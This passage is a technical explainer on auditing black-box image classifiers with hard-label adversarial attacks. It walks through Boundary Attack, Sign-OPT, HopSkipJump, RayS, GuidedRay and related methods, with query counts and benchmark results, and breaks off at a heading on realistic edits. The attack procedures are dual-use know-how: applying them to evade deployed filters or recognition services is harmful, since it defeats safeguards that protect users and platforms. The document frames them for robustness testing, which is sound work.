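# Robustness auditing of black-box image classifiers with hard-label adversarial attacks

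## What a hard-label audit is and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Classifiers screen uploads to websites, match faces and read medical scans. Many return only a final decision, such as "tiger cat" or "reject", without revealing the calculation behind it. This decision alone, without probabilities, scores or gradients, is called a hard label. A hard-label audit uses only these labels to test how robust a classifier is. The auditor submits altered versions of a picture, notes when the label changes, and works out from those changes how easily the classifier goes wrong.

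The alterations are often too small for a person to see, even when comparing the original and altered pictures. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a neural network for object recognition. The network might correctly label a picture "tiger cat", then label it "bus" after a slight but carefully chosen change to the pixel values. Most of the methods for finding such pictures, and most of the vocabulary, come from research on attacks.

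### What the classifier computes and what the auditor sees

A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes classification in two stages. First, a function F turns the picture x into a list of probabilities, one for each category, that add up to 1. The classifier C(x) then outputs the category with the largest probability. This second stage discards the probabilities, so a picture with a probability of 0.51 for "tiger cat" gets the same label as one with 0.99.

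Suppose three auditors submit the same picture of a cat, each with a different level of access to the model. The auditor with white-box access has the model's weights, so she can compute whether a small increase in each of the picture's 150,528 numbers would make "tiger cat" more or less probable. This single gradient calculation gives her a promising direction in which to alter the picture. The auditor with score-based access sees only the probabilities. If he darkens a patch of fur and "tiger cat" falls from 0.81 to 0.78, he can conclude that darkening helps, and with enough such trials he can estimate the gradient numerically. The auditor with hard-label access sees only the predicted label. If she darkens the same patch and the label is still "tiger cat", she can't tell whether the change made that label less probable.

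Sources name these levels differently. Chen and colleagues treat score-based and hard-label access as two kinds of black-box access, and so does NIST (2025), the US standards agency, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put output probabilities under grey-box access, a middle category for limited views of a system's inner workings. Readers of an audit report that claims "black-box access" therefore can't tell whether the auditor saw probabilities, which makes a large difference to how hard the search was. Casper and colleagues also describe outside-the-box access, meaning documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor with extensive outside-the-box access could still get only hard labels from the system.

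Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get black-box access at minimum, because evidence from queries is unambiguously evidence about the system, the company need not reveal its code or data, and the same test still works after the developer rebuilds the model. They concede that queries do not reveal a developer's intentions and will not suffice in every context. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors choose inputs by rules of thumb, and that black-box tests have proved unreliable at catching failures that ordinary test sets miss. Both arguments seem right, and they apply especially to hard-label audits, where any failure the auditor finds is a fact about the system but there may be others she does not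 find.

### The oracle

In this field, an oracle is a system that answers queries without showing how it reached the answers. Here, the oracle is the whole audited system, which takes an image and returns a hard label. *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Wang and Cullina, reduces the answer to a single bit, O(x). Let h(x) be the label the system returns for image x, and let y be the correct label of the original image.

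- In an untargeted search, O(x) = 1 if h(x) differs from y, and O(x) = 0 otherwise.
- In a targeted search, the auditor picks a category t in advance. O(x) = 1 if h(x) equals t, and O(x) = 0 otherwise.

For a picture of a stop sign, an untargeted search succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted search succeeds only with a chosen one, such as "speed limit". If a service returns only accept or reject, each image has only one possible wrong label, so the two searches are the same.

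Wang and Cullina count any randomized preprocessing, such as random cropping or compression, as part of O. The auditor is therefore testing a whole pipeline, and may get two different labels for the same file. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let an auditor study an input filter separately from the model behind it.

Wang and Cullina take y to be the correct label, whereas Chen and colleagues take it to be the label the classifier gives the unaltered picture. The definitions agree when the classifier labels that picture correctly. If it labels the unaltered cat a bus, then under Wang and Cullina's definition O(x) equals 1 before any search begins, and under Chen and colleagues' definition an alteration that brings the label back to "tiger cat" would count as a successful attack. An auditor can avoid both problems by starting only from pictures that the classifier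 labels correctly and reporting its errors on unaltered pictures separately.

In older papers, "oracle attack" often meant an attack with access to scores. Brendel and colleagues avoid the term because it does not specify what information the attacker gets.

### Boundary, distance and budget

Chen and colleagues define a quantity S(x) for altered versions of an image that starts out correctly labelled. S(x) is the highest probability among the wrong categories minus the probability of the correct one. If the correct category, "tiger cat", has 0.81 and the runner-up has 0.10, S is −0.71. Alterations that push the image towards an error raise S, and the label changes when S passes zero. The decision boundary is the set of images where S is zero, so the correct category and the most probable wrong one are tied. An auditor with score-based access can calculate S and see how it changes. With hard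 labels she sees only whether S is above zero, which is the same bit as O(x) in an untargeted search.

Perturbation size is the distance between the original picture and the altered one. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The two measures can rank the same alterations in opposite orders. Raising every value in the 224 by 224 picture by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.52 and an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.004. Changing only one value of the original picture, from 0 to 1, gives a distance of exactly 1 by both measures. The second alteration is therefore smaller than the first by ℓ2 but 255 times larger by ℓ∞. Readers can't interpret a report that a classifier "fails at distance 1" unless the auditor names the measure.

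Neither measure tracks human perception very well. Wang and Cullina note that many perturbations within the usual distance limits are still visible, and a repainted car is far from the original in ℓ2 distance but is still obviously a car.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong although the correct label has not changed. This last condition, label preservation, means that people would give the altered image the same label as the original. NIST likewise describes adversarial images as ones that humans still recognise as members of the original class. The oracle's output cannot show whether the condition holds, so the auditor needs other evidence. For example, if the auditor blends the cat into a photograph of a bus, the classifier will eventually output "bus" and O(x) will equal 1, but the classifier will be right. Brendel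 and colleagues warn in a footnote that "adversarial" in their algorithm means only that the image meets the success criterion, and that the classifier's new answer might make perfect sense to a human.

A query is one image submitted to the oracle, and the query budget is the number of submissions allowed per test image. Since each query returns one bit about success, a budget of 1,000 yields at most 1,000 bits to search a space of 150,528 dimensions. Chen and colleagues give three practical reasons for keeping budgets small: platforms charge for queries, may treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud, and often cap the rate. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote. At that rate, auditing 1,000 images would take more than a week with 20,000 queries each, and a little over nine hours with 1,000 each. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer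 than 1,000 queries.

### Auditor and attacker

An auditor and an attacker can run the same search code, but they differ in how they use it and on what terms. Cen and Alur define an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed beforehand, and they distinguish auditors by their relation to the organisation under test. Internal auditors belong to the organisation, while external auditors work for it under a contract that typically sets out the scope of the work. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, have no such contract, so they cannot assume that they have permission to submit thousands of altered images, which an attacker would do without asking.

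Attackers and auditors also choose test images differently. An attacker needs only one image that works, but an auditor measuring how often the classifier fails has to choose the images before knowing the outcomes and keep those on which the search found nothing, because the failure rate is a fraction of all the images tested.

Unlike an attacker, an auditor should report her access and methods. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without this information. For a hard-label audit, it should include at least the query budget, the distance measure, the source of the test images and the procedure for checking labels.

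Real attackers often use simpler methods than optimised searches. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing webpages. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them with fairly simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. A classifier could withstand an auditor's optimised perturbations well and still misclassify a cropped image.

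### Two questions

Hard-label audits ask how small a change flips the decision, and which visible feature the decision hangs on.

Chen and colleagues state the question about size as an optimisation problem: among all images x′ with O(x′) = 1, find the one closest to the original x. The answer for each original image is a number, the distance between the two.

Pixel distance cannot show which features a classifier relies on, for example that it recognises boats only when there is water behind them. To find this out, an auditor needs naturalistic edits, which change colour, texture or background but leave the image looking like a plausible photograph. If changing one feature while holding the rest fixed changes the decision, that feature is a decision-critical cue. Wang and Cullina stress that robustness to pixel-level perturbations does not necessarily imply robustness to the cues and shortcuts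 that drive decisions in real systems, so a good result on perturbation size does not replace a test of features.

### From spam filters to photographs

The idea of probing a classifier through its yes-or-no answers predates modern image recognition. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a spammer who can send test messages to an account and observe which ones the filter blocks. Earlier work had assumed that the adversary knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek's adversary has only one blocked message, one message that gets through, the ability to send queries, and a cost function that measures how far a message is from the one the spammer would ideally send. The adversary's goal is to find the lowest-cost message that passes, without necessarily learning the whole filter. Image auditors now solve very nearly the same problem, with perturbation size as the cost.

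Their algorithm for word-based filters starts from the legitimate message and moves it towards the spam. Each step undoes one difference or replaces two differences with one, and is kept only if the message still passes the filter. For linear filters, which add up a fixed weight for each word, they proved that the final message has at most twice the minimum number of word changes from the spam needed to pass, when all word changes count equally.

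Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Disguising a spam message took a median of 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the word list, and in more than half of the successful runs the number of changes was within 17% of the minimum. The algorithm needed a median of 261,000 queries for one filter with a full dictionary, and about 9,000 in the easiest setting. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start because the algorithm could not find a single word that mattered, which were 16.3% for one filter and 27.6% for the other. Lowd and Meek responded to the objection that they were helping spammers by arguing that learning a classifier's vulnerabilities is the only way to fix them.

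The method relies on each word having a fixed weight, which pixels in a deep network lack because the effect of changing one depends on all the others. In 2018, Brendel and colleagues presented the Boundary Attack, which they claimed was the first effective hard-label attack for complex models and natural images. It likewise starts from an image that already meets the success criterion and moves it towards the original. An earlier label-only method had trained a substitute network on the target's answers, but nobody had shown that it worked beyond simple datasets such as handwritten digits. Wang and Cullina (2026) search over realistic edits instead of pixels. Their method, AdvDiffEdit, is built on an image-generating model, and they propose it as a tool for auditing.

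### The steps of an audit

1. **Choose images.** The auditor draws a sample of the kind of picture the system meets in use, submits each one unaltered and sets aside those that the classifier already gets wrong. She fixes the query budget and the distance measure before going further.
2. **Search.** For each remaining picture she looks for an altered version with O(x) = 1, and stops when she is satisfied with the result or has spent the budget. The share of pictures on which she succeeds is the attack success rate.
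3. **Check validity.** People look at the altered images, and she discards any to which they would no longer give the original label.
4. **Test cues.** A realistic edit usually changes several things at once. She therefore alters the suspected feature by itself and sees whether the decision still flips.
5. **Infer.** She works out what the surviving cases establish about the classifier. The hardest part is deciding what to make of the pictures on which the search failed, because a thousand failed queries do not show that no adversarial example exists.

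## Searching for the decision boundary with labels alone

To find the smallest change that flips a decision, an auditor has to find the point on the decision boundary closest to the original image. A single hard label shows only which side of the boundary an image is on, but the auditor can work out the distance by submitting many images and comparing their labels. Methods differ mainly in how many queries they need.

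### A classifier with two inputs

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs "cat" when 3x + 4y is below 10 and "bus" otherwise. The decision boundary is the line 3x + 4y = 10. The auditor starts at (0, 0), which the classifier labels "cat", and doesn't know where the boundary is. The closest point on it is (1.2, 1.6), at an ℓ2 distance of 2.

She does know that (8, 0) is a bus, so the label must change somewhere along the x-axis between 0 and 8. She queries the midpoint, (4, 0), and gets "bus", which puts the change between 0 and 4. The next midpoint, (2, 0), is a cat, so the change lies between 2 and 4. This procedure, called binary search, halves the remaining stretch with every query. Ten queries cut the length from 8 to 8/1,024, which is less than 0.01, and she reports a distance of 3.33.

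That figure is accurate as the distance along the x-axis, but it is 67% higher than the shortest distance to the boundary. For a straight boundary, the distance along any direction is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the normal, the line perpendicular to the boundary. Here the shortest distance is 2 and the cosine for the x-axis is 0.6, which gives 2/0.6, or about 3.33. More binary search along the x-axis won't reduce this error, so she needs a direction closer to the normal.

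In an image with 150,528 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.0026 with the boundary's normal. Along that direction, a flat boundary would be nearly 400 times as far away as its nearest point, if the search reached it at all before pixel values went out of range. Brendel and colleagues note that searching along a random line counts as a hard-label attack but produces changes orders of magnitude larger than other attacks do.

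Binary search also assumes that the label changes only once along the line. If it changes several times, the search ends at one of the changes, which may not be the one nearest the original image. The distance to that point is still an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the decision.

### Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack improves the direction by trial and error. For an untargeted search it starts from pure noise, with every pixel value drawn at random from the full range, and redraws until the classifier gives a label other than the original one. For a targeted search it starts from any picture that the classifier puts in the target category. It then repeats two moves:

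1. **Sideways.** The attack adds a small random change, whose size is a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and adjusts the result so that this distance stays the same. If the label goes back to the original one, it discards the move and draws another.
2. **Inward.** If the sideways move survives, the attack shifts the image a small fraction ε of the way towards the original and checks the label again. It keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong.

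In the two-dimensional example, a walk that has reached (3.33, 0) moves sideways along a circle of radius 3.33 around the origin. A move of ten degrees upwards takes it to (3.28, 0.58), well inside the bus region, and from there it can move inward to a distance of 2.74 from the origin. A move of ten degrees downwards ends in the cat region, so the attack rejects it.

If the boundary is roughly flat at the scale of the sideways moves, about half of them should remain adversarial. The attack reduces the sideways step size δ when far fewer than half do, and increases it when about half or more do. It adjusts the inward step size ε in the same way, based on how often inward moves succeed. Close to the original image, only very small inward steps succeed, and the search has converged when ε shrinks to zero.

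The method is simple, but it discards most of the information it gathers, because a rejected move has no influence on the next draw. Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images on ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's service once allowed, one image would take about 11 hours. An auditor who only wants a change that people can barely see can stop much sooner. After about 10,000 queries in one targeted run, people would clearly have recognised the picture as a tiger cat, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

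Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack ten times on the same image, and the runs ended at essentially two different perturbations of similar size. A single run may therefore not have found the smallest possible perturbation, even after it has converged.

They also tried the attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the internet. One model recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores with its labels, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. They cropped pictures with a clearly visible logo or face to 100 by 100 pixels and checked that Clarifai identified them correctly. The attack succeeded if Clarifai then returned a different name or none.

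For some pictures, including Shell and SAP logos, the attack found changes about as small as those for ordinary research networks. Most of the others needed changes roughly 100 to 300 times larger, which sometimes left slightly noticeable noise. Brendel and colleagues concluded that the Clarifai models were harder to attack. They chose the pictures themselves and published five examples per model without a success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on a commercial service but not how often.

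### Searching over directions

A different approach optimises the direction in which the image is changed. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) define g(θ) as the distance from the original image, along direction θ, to the first point that the classifier mislabels. If there is no such point, g(θ) is infinite. The attack then searches for the direction with the smallest g(θ).

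Because g usually varies continuously with the direction, whereas a label stays the same until it flips, an auditor can use standard methods that minimise a function from its values alone. In the two-dimensional example, g is 3.333 along the x-axis and 3.258 one degree above it, so turning upwards reduces g. Cheng and colleagues' attack, Opt, also works on classifiers built from decision trees, which have no gradients.

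However, each value of g requires a binary search. The two values above differ by only 0.075, so a search to within 0.01 would give a rough estimate of the slope, and a more precise search would take more queries. Opt needs a search like this for every small turn it tries.

*Sign-OPT* (2019), a follow-up with the same first author, reduces the number of queries needed to test a turn to one. The auditor already knows that the boundary is 3.33 away along the x-axis. She turns one degree upwards and queries the point at that same distance. The label is "bus", so the boundary in the new direction must be closer than 3.33. If the label had been "cat", she would have concluded that it was further away. She learns whether the turn helped but not by how much. However, she can test ten or more turns with the queries that one binary search would take. *Sign-OPT* averages many such results to choose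 a direction to move in.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add momentum to this search in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their attack, ARS-OPT, uses its earlier moves to guess where the search is heading, then tests small turns from that predicted direction instead of the current one. They prove that an idealised version converges on the best direction at a rate of 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT.

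The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, which means roughly that it has a single valley. Real classifiers don't have to satisfy this, as the two end points of the Boundary Attack suggest. The measured benefit of ARS-OPT varies between networks. In untargeted searches against Inception-v4, another image-recognition network, ARS-OPT reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 9.30 after 10,000 queries, slightly worse than Sign-OPT's 8.79. Against the Swin Transformer, a newer design, ARS-OPT did better, reaching 7.21 compared with Sign-OPT's 9.90.

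Jinghui Chen (2020) designed RayS for ℓ∞ distance, and it does not use slopes. (HopSkipJump, below, is by Jianbo Chen.) It considers only changes that raise or lower each pixel value by the same amount r, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. The two-dimensional example has four such directions. Raising both numbers by r reaches the boundary when 7r = 10, at r ≈ 1.43, which is the smallest possible ℓ∞ change. Raising x and lowering y never reaches it.

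An image has too many possible sign patterns to try them all. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how RayS searches them. RayS starts with every sign positive and finds the distance to the boundary. It then flips all the signs at once, then each half, then each quarter, and so on through smaller blocks, keeping a flip whenever it brings the boundary closer. Starting with large blocks can produce big improvements early if neighbouring pixels tend to need the same sign. Chen also recommends RayS as a check on defended classifiers, some of which had a robust accuracy up to 28% lower under RayS than under a standard gradient-based attack.

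### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, makes use of the failed moves that the Boundary Attack discards. It starts from a picture with a wrong label and repeats three steps:

1. **Binary search.** It searches along the straight line between the current picture and the original and stops just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. **Direction estimate.** It submits many slightly altered copies of this boundary picture and works out from their labels which way the wrong region lies.
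3. **Step.** It moves the picture in that direction, away from the boundary and into the wrong region. The next binary search then brings it back to the boundary at a new place.

Moving away from the boundary can help the attack get closer to the original, as the two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the estimate at (3.33, 0) gives exactly the right direction, (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 3.33 leads to (5.33, 2.67), well inside the bus region. The straight line from there back to the origin crosses the boundary at (2, 1), only 2.24 from the origin. A second round reduces the distance to 2.08.

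For the estimate, the attack draws B random changes u, all of length 1, and queries x + δu for each, where x is the boundary picture and δ is very small. Let φ be +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it has gone back to the original one. The estimate is

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u.

The sum adds the changes that kept the label wrong and subtracts those that restored the original label. Each term then points at least slightly into the misclassified region, so the components in that direction add up. The remaining components are random and mostly cancel out.

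The cancelling works best when the labels split evenly, and usually they don't quite. Binary search never stops exactly on the boundary, and HopSkipJump keeps the end with the wrong label, so too many of the φ values are +1. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average label φ̄:

(1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(x + δu) − φ̄) u.

If 70 of 100 labels are wrong, φ̄ is 0.4. Each of the 70 then gets a weight of 0.6 and each of the other 30 a weight of −1.4, so the two groups balance. Because each label is part of the average subtracted from it, the divisor is B − 1, which keeps the expected value of the estimate unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the estimate's random error when the imbalance is large enough, on the order of 1/√B. If all the labels in a batch agree, the corrected sum is zero and the auditor learns no direction from those queries.

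To avoid such batches, the binary search must stop much closer to the boundary than δ. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. For ℓ2 distance and 150,528 values, their stopping rule requires 26 halvings per search. The number of test copies starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number. The step starts at the current distance divided by that square root, and the attack halves it until the label at the new point is wrong. At these settings, a budget of 1,000 queries allows only about five rounds.

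The paper contains a few slips that could mislead anyone implementing the attack. The pseudocode tests for φ = 0, although the text defines φ as +1 or −1. The mixing weight α applies to the original image in the formulas but to the altered image in the binary-search pseudocode. One sentence also swaps the starting points for untargeted and targeted attacks. In the experiments, untargeted attacks start from the original image blended with increasing amounts of noise, and targeted attacks start from an image in the target class.

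Chen and colleagues prove that, given the exact gradient, the procedure converges to a point where the line to the original image is perpendicular to the boundary. This is the nearest boundary point if the boundary is flat, but if it is curved, the point may only be closer than the boundary points around it. They warn that targeted searches in particular can get stuck at a poor solution.

Their 2019 comparison is dated, but it shows how much it helped to make better use of failed moves. They attacked ResNet-50 with 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. After 1,000 queries, the median ℓ2 distance in untargeted searches was 36.9 for the Boundary Attack, 33.6 for Opt and 9.75 for HopSkipJump. After 20,000 queries, the figures were 2.71, 5.26 and 0.84. Targeted searches were much harder, and HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

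### Why the number of pixel values matters

A few test points are enough to find the normal to the boundary almost exactly when the classifier has two inputs. But nearly every random change to 150,528 inputs runs almost parallel to the boundary, so each label gives very little information about the normal's direction.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for how little. If an auditor tests q perpendicular directions near a flat boundary in d dimensions and combines the signs, the squared cosine between her estimate and the true normal is on average

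(1/d) × (2(q − 1)/π + 1).

For d = 150,528, this gives a cosine of about 0.02 after 100 queries and 0.21 after 10,000. HopSkipJump draws its directions independently instead of making them perpendicular, which lowers the cosine after 10,000 queries to about 0.20. The estimate is therefore nearly 89 degrees from the normal after 100 queries and still more than 78 degrees from it after 10,000.

With these cosines, an auditor who searched from the original image along the 100-query estimate would reach a flat boundary at about 50 times its true distance, and along the 10,000-query estimate at about 5 times. Even if she tested all 150,528 mutually perpendicular directions, the cosine would reach only 0.80, because a label shows which side of the boundary a changed image falls on but not how far from it. The attacks work despite such poor estimates because each round builds on the progress of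 earlier rounds.

The formula also shows why results on tiny pictures can mislead. Many papers test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures with 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 color values. At that size, 100 queries give a cosine of 0.14, seven times the figure for a picture of ordinary size. An auditor who bases her query budget on CIFAR-10 results will set it far too low for photographs.

### Low-frequency subspaces

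One remedy is to search fewer dimensions. An attack can use only low-frequency changes, smooth patterns where neighbouring pixels change together. Xu and colleagues list several such attacks, including a version of the Boundary Attack that samples smooth noise and QEBA, which estimates directions as HopSkipJump does but in a smaller space.

If the auditor allows only 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 independent changes, a sixteenth of 150,528, the same 100 queries give a cosine of about 0.08 instead of 0.02, but only with the part of the normal inside the smaller space. The restriction improves the overall estimate if that part makes up more than a sixteenth of the normal's squared length, which means the classifier has to be more sensitive to smooth patterns than to an average pattern.

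This seems to hold for the networks that Xu and colleagues tested. Restricting ARS-OPT to 9,408 dimensions cut its mean ℓ2 distance on Inception-v4 from 46.6 to 25.0 after 2,000 queries, and from 9.3 to 3.9 after 10,000. The restriction made far more difference on that network than momentum did.

However, the search can't find anything outside the chosen space. If a classifier is robust to smooth patterns but changes its label when a faint speckle is added, the auditor will report too large a distance, and more queries won't correct it. The restriction also hurt Xu and colleagues' variant PARS-OPT, which takes suggested directions from other classifiers to which the attacker has full access. With good suggestions from two such classifiers, PARS-OPT reached 9.9 on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, but the result worsened to 20.5 when it also drew its random directions from the smaller space.

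### Paths that allow for the shape of the boundary

Some attacks save queries by assuming that the boundary is nearly flat. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) explains the geometry behind two of them, SurFree and CGBA. Both use a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to a known boundary point. If the boundary is a straight line in the plane of the semicircle, the semicircle crosses it exactly at the point nearest to the original, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle.

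In the two-dimensional example, the semicircle from (0, 0) to (3.33, 0) passes through (1.2, 1.6). One binary search along it finds the true distance of 2, whereas HopSkipJump's distance was still 2.08 after two rounds, even with a perfect direction estimate.

A picture has many possible planes, and the semicircle finds the best point only within the plane the attack has chosen. SurFree picks planes at random, while CGBA uses queries to estimate the normal and picks the plane that contains the estimate. Sun measured how far such estimates were from the normal within the plane, using small CIFAR-10 pictures, and found errors of about 48 degrees with a starting batch of 10 queries and 38 degrees with 40. CGBA works despite these errors, and Sun suggests that even a poor estimate tends to point into the wrong region.

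The assumption that the boundary is flat suits some searches better than others. Sun estimated curvature during attacks and found that boundaries were much more curved in targeted searches than in untargeted ones, and more curved for ordinary classifiers than for those trained to resist attacks. A variant called CGBA-H uses a different path for targeted searches. Sun's own attack, CDBA, treats the boundary as an arc of a circle with unknown curvature.

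The improvement is small. In targeted searches on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures, CDBA reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 62.8 after 1,000 queries, compared with 63.9 for CGBA-H and 89.1 for CGBA. Sun also found that following the curved path closely could lead into a local minimum, where every nearby move makes things worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. He therefore made the attack follow the path less closely, which slowed early progress slightly but gave better results by 1,000 queries.

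### Better starts for targeted searches

An untargeted search can start from almost any noisy image, but a targeted search has to start from an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class, usually a different photograph altogether. Two recent attacks focus on this early phase of the search.

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) presents TEA, an attack that uses the content of the picture. Suppose the auditor wants a picture that looks like a spoonbill but gets the label "bee-eater". TEA starts from a photograph of a bee-eater and marks its edges, on the theory that edges do much to preserve the label. It then blends everything except the edges towards the spoonbill, submitting a query after each step, until the label changes. Next it does the same in small patches, fading the blend towards the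 rim of each patch to avoid creating new edges. After 25 failures in a row, it switches to CGBA-H.

On 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures, TEA reduced the median ℓ2 distance for ResNet-50 to 46.8 after 500 queries. It handed over to the second attack after about 600 queries on average. After 1,000 queries, the median distance was 41.1 for the combined attack and 52.1 for its closest rival, AHA, which uses the results of earlier queries to guide its search. After 5,000 queries, both were at about 18.

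Yuan and colleagues study the same problem for ℓ∞ distance. RayS starts with all signs positive, a direction unrelated to the target category, and in their targeted ImageNet tests it never succeeded within 5,000 queries. Their attack, GuidedRay, gets a direction by comparing a photograph from the target category with the original image. Each sign is positive where the photograph's pixel value is higher and negative where it is lower. In a preliminary test on ImageNet, 10.1% of directions made this way led into the target category, compared with 0.5% of directions made from unrelated photographs.

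Most directions still fail, so GuidedRay makes many by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise to the photograph. It tests one point along each with a single query. If the classifier returns the target label, GuidedRay accepts the direction and switches to RayS's block-flipping search. Otherwise it tries the next direction, even though the rejected one might have worked at another distance.

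GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet pictures within 5,000 queries when given one target photograph, and on 77.4% when given 30. Finding a usable direction seems to be the main obstacle. In a separate test with one photograph, the starting phase found such a direction for only 42.0% of pictures, even with 10,000 queries.

The choice of attack matters most when success is rare. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries, while none of the four other attacks tested exceeded 1.3%. An auditor who used only one of those four would have reported less than a quarter as many failures as GuidedRay found.

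### Query counts and distances in 2025 and 2026

The table gives results for undefended ImageNet classifiers. Each ℓ2 figure is the distance the search had reached when the budget ran out. Each percentage is the attack success rate within the stated ℓ∞ limit.

| Attack | Classifier and goal | Measure | Result by number of queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT, 9,408 dimensions | Inception-v4, untargeted | mean ℓ2 | 25.0 at 2,000; 3.9 at 10,000 | Xu and colleagues |
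| PARS-OPT, two helper classifiers | Inception-v4, untargeted | mean ℓ2 | 9.9 at 2,000; 3.1 at 10,000 | Xu and colleagues |
| ARS-OPT, 9,408 dimensions | Inception-v4, targeted | mean ℓ2 | 59.2 at 2,000; 15.4 at 10,000; 7.4 at 20,000 | Xu and colleagues |
| CDBA | ResNet-50, targeted | mean ℓ2 | 73.9 at 500; 62.8 at 1,000 | Sun |
| TEA, then CGBA-H | ResNet-50, targeted | median ℓ2 | 41.1 at 1,000; 18.3 at 5,000; 4.0 at 20,000 | Swaminathan and Akgün |
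| GuidedRay | DenseNet-121, untargeted | ℓ∞ up to 0.03 | 67.6% at 1,000; 93.9% at 5,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| GuidedRay, one photograph | DenseNet-121, targeted | ℓ∞ up to 0.2 | 24.6% at 1,000; 40.2% at 5,000 | Yuan and colleagues |

On a scale of 0 to 255, the typical change in the first row is about 12 steps per pixel value after 2,000 queries and 2 steps after 10,000. TEA's typical change is about 27 steps after 1,000 queries, which is easy to see, and under 3 after 20,000. The ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 allows changes of about 8 steps per value. The limit of 0.2 in the last row allows 51, so a successful attack there needn't be subtle.

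NIST's estimate that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries fits only the easier cases. Within 1,000 queries, an untargeted attack with a modest ℓ∞ limit succeeds on about two thirds of images. A targeted attack that makes a change too small to notice still takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries.

Newer attacks aren't always better. In untargeted searches on Inception-v4, QEBA, from 2020, beat both the full and the 9,408-dimension versions of ARS-OPT at every budget that Xu and colleagues report, with 16.5 after 2,000 queries and 3.7 after 10,000. On the Swin Transformer, the 9,408-dimension version beat QEBA, but the full version was still behind. PARS-OPT with two helpers beat all three on Inception-v4, but the helpers must be similar classifiers whose internals the auditor can access, and she may not have any for an unusual task. On ImageNet, GuidedRay's untargeted results are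 nearly the same as those of RayS, which reached 93.4% within 5,000 queries.

Figures from different papers are hardly comparable. In targeted searches on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance after 20,000 queries is 10.95 in Chen and colleagues' paper and 79.6 in Swaminathan and Akgün's. The teams used different images, but that seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. On VGG16, Swaminathan and Akgün report the same HopSkipJump distance, 85.219, at 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 queries, so the attack had evidently stalled, perhaps because of its settings or the code.

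An auditor who ran only that version would have concluded that the classifier was far more robust than it is. She can guard against this by first testing her code on a public classifier with known results. If her budget allows, she can also run two or three different attacks on each picture and keep the smallest distance, since every distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true one.

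## Flipping a decision with realistic edits

A pixel search gives the auditor a distance and a pattern of noise, but the noise reveals little about which image features the classifier uses. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, object that such noise is unlikely to occur in use and doesn't explain why the decision changed or how to prevent the error. Mistakes on ordinary photographs often have a more visible cause. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, give the example of a classifier that relies on the sea to recognise sharks and may therefore misclassify a shark lying on sand. Shifting each pixel value by two or three steps can't produce that change of background.

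Pixel distance also exaggerates changes that people barely notice, such as the slight rotations and shifts that Zhao and colleagues mention. As an extreme case, take a 224 by 224 picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel switches almost every value between 0 and 1, so the ℓ2 distance is about 388, the largest possible at that size, even though the picture looks the same.

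Realistic edits can be large in pixel distance, so the auditor needs something other than a pixel-distance limit to keep the image plausible. She can restrict the edits to a fixed kind, such as rotation, or produce them with an image generator.

### Rotations and colours
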